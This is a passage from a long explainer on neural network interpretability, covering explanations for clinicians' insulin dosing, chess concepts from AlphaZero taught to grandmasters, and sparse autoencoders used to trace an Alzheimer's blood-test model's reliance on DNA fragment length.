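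Three specialists judged the feature, direction and size of each score. They considered 52.5% of the original items and 74.3% of the revised ones fully correct, but "correct" here meant consistent with medical knowledge. The rules had changed only the explanation, not the network, so they could make an explanation more plausible but less faithful. If the network had treated the rise in glucose as a reason to lower the dose, the revised explanation would have hidden a dangerous mistake that the original exposed.

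Eight clinicians then chose insulin doses for 40 cases in three rounds, at least a week apart. They worked without AI in the first round, saw the AI's recommended dose in the second, and saw both the dose and its explanation in the third. He and colleagues compared the clinicians' choices with doses agreed on by three specialists.

| What clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (out of 10) |
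|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from the first round to the third was statistically significant and came mainly from less experienced clinicians. The further gain from showing the explanation along with the dose was not significant. Everyone saw the same cases and went through the conditions in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

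In ten more cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation's scores among the facts. The benefit shrank or turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. The clinicians had evidently paid some attention to the explanations' content, unlike the fraud analysts, whose decisions were much the same with useless explanations. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the loss may have been a sensible drop in confidence.

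A language model, which is also a neural network, can give its reasons in ordinary medical prose. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system that writes its rationale only after it has selected a dose, so a persuasive but mistaken argument can't change the treatment. But because the rationale justifies a choice already made, a doctor can't assume it describes how the system made that choice.

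None of these experiments with clinicians measured whether patients did better. A trial could test this by randomly assigning patients to usual care, advice alone or advice with an explanation. With enough patients, the groups would be similar at the start, so a clear difference in survival would be due to the advice. The trial would show the average effect, but not what another dose would have done for any one patient. Good results on old records can't replace such a trial. Festor and colleagues cite a kidney injury alert system that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

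## Chess ideas from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to test whether experts can learn something new from a neural network, because chess programs are much stronger than any human player and may rely on ideas that people don't know yet. Unlike a doctor choosing a patient's dose, a chess player can also go back to the same position and try a different move.

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game.

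### What the network and the search contribute

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's result (the value). The value runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The search then tries sequences of moves. It concentrates on moves that have a high probability or have led to good positions so far, and uses the network to evaluate each new position it reaches. After many trials, the program plays the move the search tried most often.

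Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet bishop move 10%. The search initially explores mainly the capture, but the capture leads to positions with values near 0, while the bishop move leads to positions with values near 0.4. The search shifts towards the bishop move, and the program plays it. An explanation of the network alone would cover the initial preference for the capture, but not the final choice of the bishop move.

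The training program also uses the search to improve the network. After each game, it adjusts the network so that its policy moves closer to the search's choices and its value closer to the game's result. The network's first guess gradually comes to include some of what the search would have found.

### Human concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar chess concepts inside the network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and the mobility of the pieces. The researchers calculated each concept's score for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then trained a probe, a small model that tries to read the score from the network's internal values:

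$$g(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of internal values at one layer, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns while the network stays unchanged.

On new positions, the probes recovered many concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. They did much worse on the network's raw input and on an untrained network, so training had made the concepts easier to read. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's value for a position from the difference between the two sides' counts of each type of piece. The resulting weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn from books.

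But a network may not use every concept that a probe can read from it. Suppose a toy network has two internal values, $z_1$ for king safety and $z_2$ for the number of pawns, and its output is $z_1$. A probe can read the number of pawns perfectly from $z_2$, even though changing $z_2$ would not affect the output.

McGrath and colleagues found a likely example in AlphaZero of a concept that a network encodes but doesn't use. Stockfish's "imbalance" score concerns the combination of pieces that each side has. Probes could read this score from early layers but not from the last layer before the network splits into policy and value. The score also contributed almost nothing when the researchers used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's value estimates. But probes measure only correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change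 the network's activations and see whether its output changes.

### Finding concepts without names

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to look for concepts that nobody had named, whereas a probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined.

The study began with 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the final version and a slightly weaker, earlier version chose different moves. AlphaZero must have learned to prefer the final version's move late in its training, so the ideas behind that move were probably advanced.

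For each position, the search supplies a sequence of moves that it preferred, called a line, and others that it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line contained more of some concept. They represented the concept as a vector $v$, a list with one number for each of the network's internal values at a given layer, and looked for the simplest vector that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

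$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the internal values at step $t$ of the preferred and rejected lines. The norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$. Minimising it makes most of them zero, so the concept depends on only a few internal values. When the concept is something the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The optimisation problem is convex, so a standard program can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. As written, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the conditions, so a working program has to exclude it.

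Suppose there are just three internal values:

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 4) | (2, 0, −3) |
| 2 | (6, 1, 3) | (4, 3, 2) | (2, −2, 1) |

The vector (1, 0, 0) works because the first value is higher in the preferred line at both steps. The vector (0, 0, 1) fails at the first step.

A vector that fits the lines from one position may not apply to any other position, or may describe an idea that players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters.

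The first filter was teachability. The researchers looked for other positions where the concept's vector distinguished the preferred line from a rejected one, and called these the concept's prototypes. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they report, the student trained on prototypes improved much more. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

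The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in the network's internal values, first using positions from grandmaster games and then using positions from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error with human games} - \text{error with AlphaZero's games}$$

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns they used. This filter removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

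Grandmasters might already know an idea that has a high novelty score but rarely play it because it is too risky with limited time on the clock.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether their vectors could influence the network's moves. They pushed its internal values towards a concept's vector and counted how often its preferred move matched a known solution. It matched more often after this change, especially with the vectors that had done best in earlier tests. But the puzzles covered standard strategic themes, such as open files and pawn advances, so the results support the method in general but can't confirm that any particular new concept affects AlphaZero's moves.

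### Four grandmasters solve puzzles

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, most of which differed between players.

In the first phase, the grandmasters had two hours to choose a move in each of 12 or 16 positions. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its lines. In the third, they had two hours for the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

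The preprint gives the results as percentages. The puzzle counts show how small some of the gains were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 out of 16.

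Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### A concept learned and a concept missed

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept in the first phase and two of four in the third. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, which provokes Black into attacking it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, but the pawn move has weakened the protection around Black's king.

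In one continuation, White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. After this sacrifice, White is better if Black's pawn is on h6 but losing if it is still on its original square. A strong player can check this and see why the detour matters. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

In the third phase, the same grandmaster found a bishop move that forced an enemy rook into a passive position before White began to play on the other side of the board. In another puzzle, the grandmaster found a bishop move that discouraged a pawn advance and made Black's pieces more active.

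Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. This could describe many good chess moves, and the researchers admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. Their method doesn't produce a written description. They also looked for statistical links between this concept and familiar ones, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. However, 29% of all possible links between concepts were present in their analysis, so a link isn't very distinctive.

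Another grandmaster failed to learn a concept about playing for space while behind in material (the total value of a player's pieces). In the first phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance near the king. After studying the full line, which included a queen move the grandmaster had missed, the grandmaster wrote, "Seems convincing to me."

In the third phase, AlphaZero again didn't try to win back the lost material and instead advanced a pawn on the other side of the board. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black could use a rook to hold on to the extra material. In AlphaZero's line, that rook is badly placed, and White keeps advancing the pawn to weaken Black's position. The grandmaster had found the earlier explanation convincing but couldn't apply the idea to a new position.

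### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much the grandmasters would have improved without AlphaZero's lines. They might have improved because they got used to the type of puzzle. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

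Studying the lines could also have encouraged the players to consider surprising moves more often, without teaching them any specific concept. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players already look for such moves. Their experiment with student networks addressed the same problem by training one student on random positions. A similar human study could show some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then give everyone the same final puzzles.

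*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, suggests another explanation. Players may know the relevant concept but choose the wrong move because they overlook something several moves ahead. In the bishop example, provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea, but it is hard to calculate that the weakness makes a queen sacrifice work.

The journal version reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. With eight concepts improving and two getting worse, the usual calculation gives at least 0.3. The gain could still be significant with an error of 0.3, but the evidence would be much weaker. If each concept were equally likely to improve or get worse, at least eight of the ten would improve about once in 18 attempts.

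The scoring is also a problem because the correct answer was whatever AlphaZero played. In one drawn position, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that led directly to a draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent more chances to go wrong. Different versions of AlphaZero can also favor different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained the network four times and compared its policies, without search, in a well-known opening position. One popular reply had a probability of 92.8% in one version and 5.5% in another, which favored a different reply. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

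The scoring may also have hidden some learning. In the third phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer. A correct move with incorrect reasoning counted as wrong too.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person would look at a new position and predict whether the machine's concept applies there. This would separate recognising the concept from calculating the best move. The program could also write quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding.

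### A chess network that looks ahead

Other researchers have tried to work out how chess networks choose moves without a search. Much of this work uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that its network represents future moves in chess puzzles and uses these representations to choose its next move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to longer sequences. Cruz altered a position slightly, recorded the network's internal values for one square, and copied them into its calculation for the original position. If the network then gave the correct move a much lower probability, it had probably been using information about that square. Copying the values for squares involved in later moves often had this effect. Probes could also detect where the player's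 pieces would go up to the seventh move of a sequence, counting both sides' moves, though with low accuracy at that distance. How far the network looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

But a network can find the right move and still play another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied Leela's final calculation to the internal values at each layer to see which move that layer favoured. It collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

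The network had looked ahead in these puzzles too. Probes could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. In one forgotten checkmate, blocking a single connection that carried information about the second move lowered the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was therefore using the information, but not enough to play the correct move.

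Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe moves too strongly. They altered the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 that it had solved before. Leela's search can also find the forgotten moves given enough time. Anyone who looked only at the intermediate layers could find a correct winning plan and wrongly predict that the network would play it.

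Findings about a chess network may also depend on the version of chess it plays and the skill level it is set to. The network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but is closer to an amateur at Chess960, a version that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies a network that imitates human players of different strengths. Setting it to a higher skill level made it rely on deeper layers, even though its weights stayed the same.

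*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tries to make Leela's calculations easier to follow. It uses methods related to sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal values using many components, only a few of which are active at once.

### What players can use

Most players can't work out an idea from a few examples as a world champion can. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the move sequences chess programs recommend are often too demanding for people, especially non-experts. A program may correctly evaluate a position as winning, but that is little help to a player who can't find the precise moves needed to win.

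An explanation in words could be easier to use. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) compares two possible moves and describes what becomes true after one but not the other, such as an enemy piece having fewer squares to move to. It then checks whether the same idea holds in continuations not used to produce the explanation. Eight language models often failed this test because their explanations relied on superficial features of the position. The method provides the verbal explanations that Schut and colleagues' concepts lack, but its examples use terms that chess players already know, and a new idea might not have a name yet.

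People have nevertheless learned from game-playing programs without such explanations. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Marc Lanctot cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared. The book attributes the improvement to the programs' unconventional moves, which encouraged players to abandon some traditional strategies. Players can benefit from copying a strong move without knowing why the program played it, so better play alone doesn't show that they understand the program.

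## An Alzheimer's blood test and the signal its model used

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, known as cell-free DNA, into the blood. Prima Mente, an AI company that studies brain diseases, trained a neural network to detect Alzheimer's disease from it. Even an expert has little intuition to check an explanation of the network's decisions against, because nobody can look at a piece of DNA and tell whether the person it came from has Alzheimer's. A chess player who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves, by contrast, can play on and see what happens.

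Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes an attempt to find out what the network was using. Goodfire, which sells tools for working out what happens inside neural networks, did the study with Prima Mente. The researchers expected the network to rely on chemical marks on the DNA, but they concluded that it relied mainly on the length of the DNA pieces.

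### What the blood sample contains

A typical fragment of cell-free DNA is about 167 letters long, each letter an A, C, G or T. Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to some of the Cs. The pattern of tags, known as methylation, differs between cell types, so it can indicate whether a fragment came from a nerve cell or an immune cell. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation.

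A fragment's length depends partly on how the cell packed its DNA, which winds around clusters of protein called nucleosomes. According to *Cell-Free DNA Fragmentomics*, about 147 letters wrap around each nucleosome and about 20 more link it to the next. The most common fragment length, 166 letters, is roughly one nucleosome plus one link, because enzymes don't cut DNA at random. Unusual lengths can reflect differences in packing or in how the cell died. Cancer researchers already use them to look for tumours, but Goodfire found no systematic attempt to use them for Alzheimer's.

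*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) introduced three versions of Prima Mente's network, Pleiades. The largest has 7 billion weights and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for one DNA letter or one methyl group. A second network turns Pleiades's internal values into a diagnosis. It combines the values for all the fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into a single summary of the patient.

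A reviewer can't read any of these stages. One blood sample contains millions of fragments, and a string such as GATTCAG means nothing to a layperson and very little to a biologist. A heatmap over the letters would not show clearly that length mattered, because length is a property of the whole fragment. Pleiades's internal values for each fragment are a long list of unlabeled numbers.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

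A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few components. It addresses superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has internal values by using each value to help represent several properties. A single value may then have no clear meaning of its own.

Training a common type of sparse autoencoder involves four steps:

1. The encoder multiplies a fragment's internal values by its own weights, which gives a score for every component. There are usually several times more components than internal values.
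2. The encoder keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. Each component has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the original one. The decoder multiplies each direction by the component's score and adds up the results.
4. The training program compares this sum with the original list and adjusts the weights and directions to reduce the difference. It then repeats the process with more fragments.

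In symbols, the program looks for the weights and directions that minimise

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2, \quad \text{where} \quad \hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i \quad \text{and} \quad z = \text{TopK}\big(W(x - b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original list, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $W$ contains the encoder's weights, $z_i$ is the score of component $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. The encoder subtracts a fixed list $b$ at the start, and the decoder adds it back at the end.

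Suppose there are only two internal values, (1.2, 1.6), and $b$ is zero. Three components have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same numbers as its weights. The scores are then 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If $k$ is 1, only the third is kept, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (1.2, 1.6) exactly. If that component is active only for short fragments, its score indicates that a fragment is short, which neither internal value did alone.

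Makhzani and Frey (2013) described this procedure in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, long before researchers applied it to large language models. Many later versions kept all the positive scores and added a penalty for large ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that the penalty also shrinks every score towards zero, and that keeping the top $k$ avoids this. Goodfire used a variant from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the $n \times k$ highest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated fragment can use more components than a simple one.

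Nothing in the training objective concerns biology, and researchers have to name the components by looking at which inputs activate them. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the components are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from known components. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of those components, while still reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. On real networks, they fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, and the components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training. A component can therefore have a sensible name without being something the network uses.

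### From 7 billion weights to 11 features

Goodfire first used probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. As the chess studies showed, a network may contain information it never uses, so the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the Alzheimer's diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

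These nine reasons probably all reflect one quantity, fragment length. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist explained that an autoencoder tends to split a continuous quantity into patches. One component might be most active for fragments of about 150 letters and another for about 170. When the researchers plotted Pleiades's internal values in three dimensions, the lengths formed a smooth U-shaped curve. They also measured how sharply the curve bends and thought that 147 and 167 letters stood out, which would match the nucleosome. But in their write-up they call 167 a point of minimum curvature in one place and a peak in another, so this part of the evidence is hard to interpret.

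The next step was to build a model that people could read. The researchers chose seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a nucleosome. They calculated each one at 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They then replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. To pick the features, they drew 100 random resamples of the training group and kept those that the selection procedure chose in at least 90. Eleven remained, and these went into a logistic regression:

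$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_{11} r_{11})}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of Alzheimer's, $r_1$ to $r_{11}$ are the person's ranks, and $b$ and the $w$'s are numbers learned from the training group. Anyone with a calculator could check the result for one patient.

The training group had 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of them with Alzheimer's. The test group had 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA. Goodfire reports the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with Alzheimer's gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 ways to pair a person who had the disease with one who didn't, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the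 model ranked about 122 of those pairs correctly.

| Features in the simple model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The cell-type features estimate how much of the DNA came from each kind of cell. On these figures, fragment length is the only feature type that predicts Alzheimer's on its own. But the interval for length ranges from slightly better than guessing to almost perfect, and it overlaps widely with the interval for methylation. Because every model was tested on the same 25 people, comparing the models directly could be more precise than comparing their intervals, but Goodfire doesn't report a direct comparison. The gain from 0.78 to 0.84 is far too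 small to be certain about with so few people.

Overfitting is a risk for a model with 2,478 candidate features and 81 people, but Goodfire reduced the risk by evaluating the model on a separate group, although it tried six sets of features on that group. *The dangers of data double dipping* warns that blood tests for Alzheimer's look better than they are when researchers build and evaluate them on the same data.

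### Does the small model explain the large one?

Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* gives the full Pleiades system an AUROC of about 0.82, close to the small model's 0.78. Similar scores don't show that the small model has captured what Pleiades does, because two equally accurate tests can still disagree about individual patients. If each is right about 20 of 25 people and they are wrong about different people, they give opposite answers for 10 of them. The 0.82 also comes from the original Pleiades preprint, so it may not be based on the same patients as the 0.78.

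A better check would compare the regression's outputs with Pleiades's person by person, including the cases where Pleiades is wrong. Goodfire doesn't publish such a comparison. The regression also seems to have been trained on the patients' diagnoses rather than on Pleiades's outputs. If so, it would have found whatever length patterns distinguish the two groups, whether or not Pleiades uses them.

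The two analyses also describe different things, since the nine components concern single fragments while each of the 11 features summarises many fragments from one region. Even if Pleiades relies on length, the classifier on top could combine the lengths in some other way. The researchers, not the autoencoder, chose to focus on short fragments, partly because cancer studies had already linked them to disease.

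Changing the input or the model's internal values would give more convincing evidence. Researchers could lengthen or shorten the fragments, keep the methylation as similar as possible, and see whether the diagnosis changes. They could also remove the nine components and measure how much accuracy Pleiades loses. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for prospective customers, mentions that the team removed the main signals to look for subtler ones, but it gives no results.

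This uncertainty matters less to someone who only wants a blood test, because the logistic regression can make predictions without Pleiades and researchers can test it on new patients like any other model. Rudin advised using a readable model from the start. Here the researchers built one after using the network to get ideas about what to measure, an approach Goodfire calls "hypothesis triage".

Goodfire's researchers may not have needed the network. According to the blog post *Methodological disaster zone*, a common criticism of advanced interpretability methods is that they are often no better than simple data analysis. The comparison of length, methylation and cell type used only logistic regression, so anyone who had thought of including fragment length could have run it without Pleiades. Goodfire would answer that its researchers had expected methylation to matter most until they looked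 inside the network.

A neurologist could see that the small model raised a patient's score because short fragments were unusually common at a certain region. They would find it harder to judge whether that should indicate Alzheimer's, because nobody has established a mechanism. Some of the model's 11 features lie near genes with known or plausible links to the disease, but Goodfire says further work is needed to show whether the regions control those genes.

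### Disease or sample handling

The signal could also come from changes in the blood after it was drawn. Blood cells begin to break down in the tube and release their own DNA. A review, *Emerging frontiers of cell-free DNA fragmentomics*, cites evidence that this contaminates samples in a common type of tube after about six hours. *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels* compared cancer patients' blood that waited at most six hours, from a hospital near the laboratory, with blood that waited up to 24 hours, from remote hospitals. It found that the delay can produce long DNA fragments.

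This would distort a measure such as the share of short fragments. If 200 of 1,000 fragments are short, the share is 20%. Adding 250 long fragments from burst blood cells would reduce it to 16%, even if the patient's health hadn't changed. If the healthy volunteers' blood had sat longer than the patients', short fragments would look like a sign of Alzheimer's. The network would then be using the equivalent of the copyright tag on the horse pictures, but nobody could spot it by looking.

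Equipment and storage also matter. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared seven DNA extraction kits and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in blood processed immediately than in archived samples. Careful handling can prevent some of these problems. The study found no significant difference in fragment size between ordinary tubes processed within an hour and preservative tubes processed after one or three days.

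As a precaution, Goodfire ranked the regions within each person, which removes any effect that shifts all the regions equally but not one that affects some regions more than others. It also tested on a separate group, so an accident of handling in the first study would have to recur in the second to produce the same result. That could still happen if both studies collected patients' blood in clinics and volunteers' blood elsewhere. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may simply correlate with such a confounder, and that only experiments could establish a biological cause.

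The researchers also ran their final classifier on data from people with Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62, so it was no better than guessing. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, not to brain disease in general. The classifier may instead fail on samples from a different source, whatever the disease. A study that processed blood from Alzheimer's patients, Parkinson's patients and healthy people together could separate the two explanations.

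### What has happened since

Both companies have an interest in the result. Prima Mente is developing Pleiades for clinical use, and Goodfire presents the study as a customer story. The Cognitive Revolution reported that Goodfire had just raised \$150 million at a valuation of \$1.25 billion. Goodfire's sales page, *Life Sciences*, calls the study the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks). In the interview, the company's chief technology officer more cautiously called it an early pilot study that needed more groups of patients.

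Goodfire has said that validation in larger groups is under way and that a publication will follow. Goodfire's *Research*, which lists its work up to June 2026, includes no follow-up. The abstract of Prima Mente's 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions cell-free DNA but gives no Alzheimer's result. There has been little independent comment. Decoding Bio's newsletter summarised the study favourably but did not repeat the analysis.

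More data may come from SANDBOX, a clinical study using Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK, according to the trade magazine GEN. A DNA test would also have to compete with existing blood tests, which can indicate whether the proteins characteristic of Alzheimer's are building up in the brain. National Geographic's *What Alzheimer’s Blood Tests Can’t Tell You About Your Dementia Risk* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared four blood tests for signs of changes associated with the disease.

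### Labels from known biology

Researchers who apply sparse autoencoders to other biological models can often check the components' labels against databases. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. They split the 320 internal values at each layer into 10,240 components and compared these components with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a database where experts record things like binding sites.

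A component counted as a match for a label if its F1 score was above 0.5. The score is high only when most of the places where the component is active have the label and the component is active in most of the labelled examples. Up to 2,548 components per layer met this threshold, compared with at most 46 of the original internal values.

The scoring rule made a large difference for some components. One was active at just two positions in a type of protein region hundreds of letters long. It was active at only 1.1% of the labelled positions, but in every region. Simon and Zou counted regions, which seems reasonable for a component that responds to a small but distinctive part.

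They also ran a control that would be useful for Pleiades. They shuffled ESM-2's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained new autoencoders on the result. None of the new components matched the more complex biological labels, although hundreds still matched single amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. An autoencoder can evidently pick up simple properties of the input from a network that has learned nothing. Fragment length is a fairly simple property, so a shuffled version of Pleiades might also produce components that correlate with it. That would make the labels of the original components less impressive, but it would not undermine the estimate of how much those components contribute to the diagnosis.

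*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found similar results in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many species. It tested components from the model against 55 known features of the human genome. The components were easier to interpret than the model's raw internal values for 42 of the features, and the F1 score exceeded 0.7 for 26.

A matching label still doesn't show that a model has learned cause and effect. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined Geneformer, a model trained on the activity of genes in single cells. About 52% of its 82,525 components matched an entry in at least one of five databases. Kendiukhov then used data from cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time, and the components responded to 92 of the 100 suppressed genes. But 48 of those 100 genes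 are known to control others, and the response matched the controlled genes in only three of those 48 cases. The databases are incomplete, which may explain some of the failures.

### Components that match nothing

Across all the layers, fewer than 20% of the protein components matched a Swiss-Prot label. Some of the gaps were due to labels missing from the database. For example, one component was active at one position in a short pattern called a Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. A second database confirmed that the exception also contained the pattern, so its label was probably missing from Swiss-Prot.

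Simon and Zou asked a language model to write descriptions for components without a label. They tested 1,200 components, some labelled and some not, by having the language model predict from its descriptions how active each component would be on new proteins. The median correlation with the true activity was 0.72. This is a form of forward simulation, although the language model also saw database information about the proteins. A biologist can use a description that passes this test to predict when a component will be active, but not to learn what the pattern does in a living cell or whether it does anything.

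Kendiukhov looked for indirect evidence about the unmatched components in Geneformer and found that 95% to 98.5% of them tended to be active together with labelled ones, which suggests that most aren't random noise. But the analysis sorted almost all the components at each layer into just 6 to 12 groups, so nearly any component would have shared a group with a labelled one. Kendiukhov concludes that the unmatched components have yet to be shown to mean anything biologically.

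The important components in Pleiades were easier to name because they followed fragment length, which anyone can measure by counting letters. If the components had followed a pattern nobody had thought to measure, the researchers would have had no measurements to compare them with and no obvious features for a simple model.

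## Tracing a language model's answer through its internal steps

The Alzheimer's study picked out nine components that mattered to a diagnosis, but it didn't show how the network calculated with them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has tried to trace the calculation itself. Its method charts the steps between a question and one word of the answer in what is called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

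### Building the graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. In its layers, attention moves information between tokens, for instance from the name of a city to the end of the sentence. Groups of neurons, the network's individual units, then process the information at each token.

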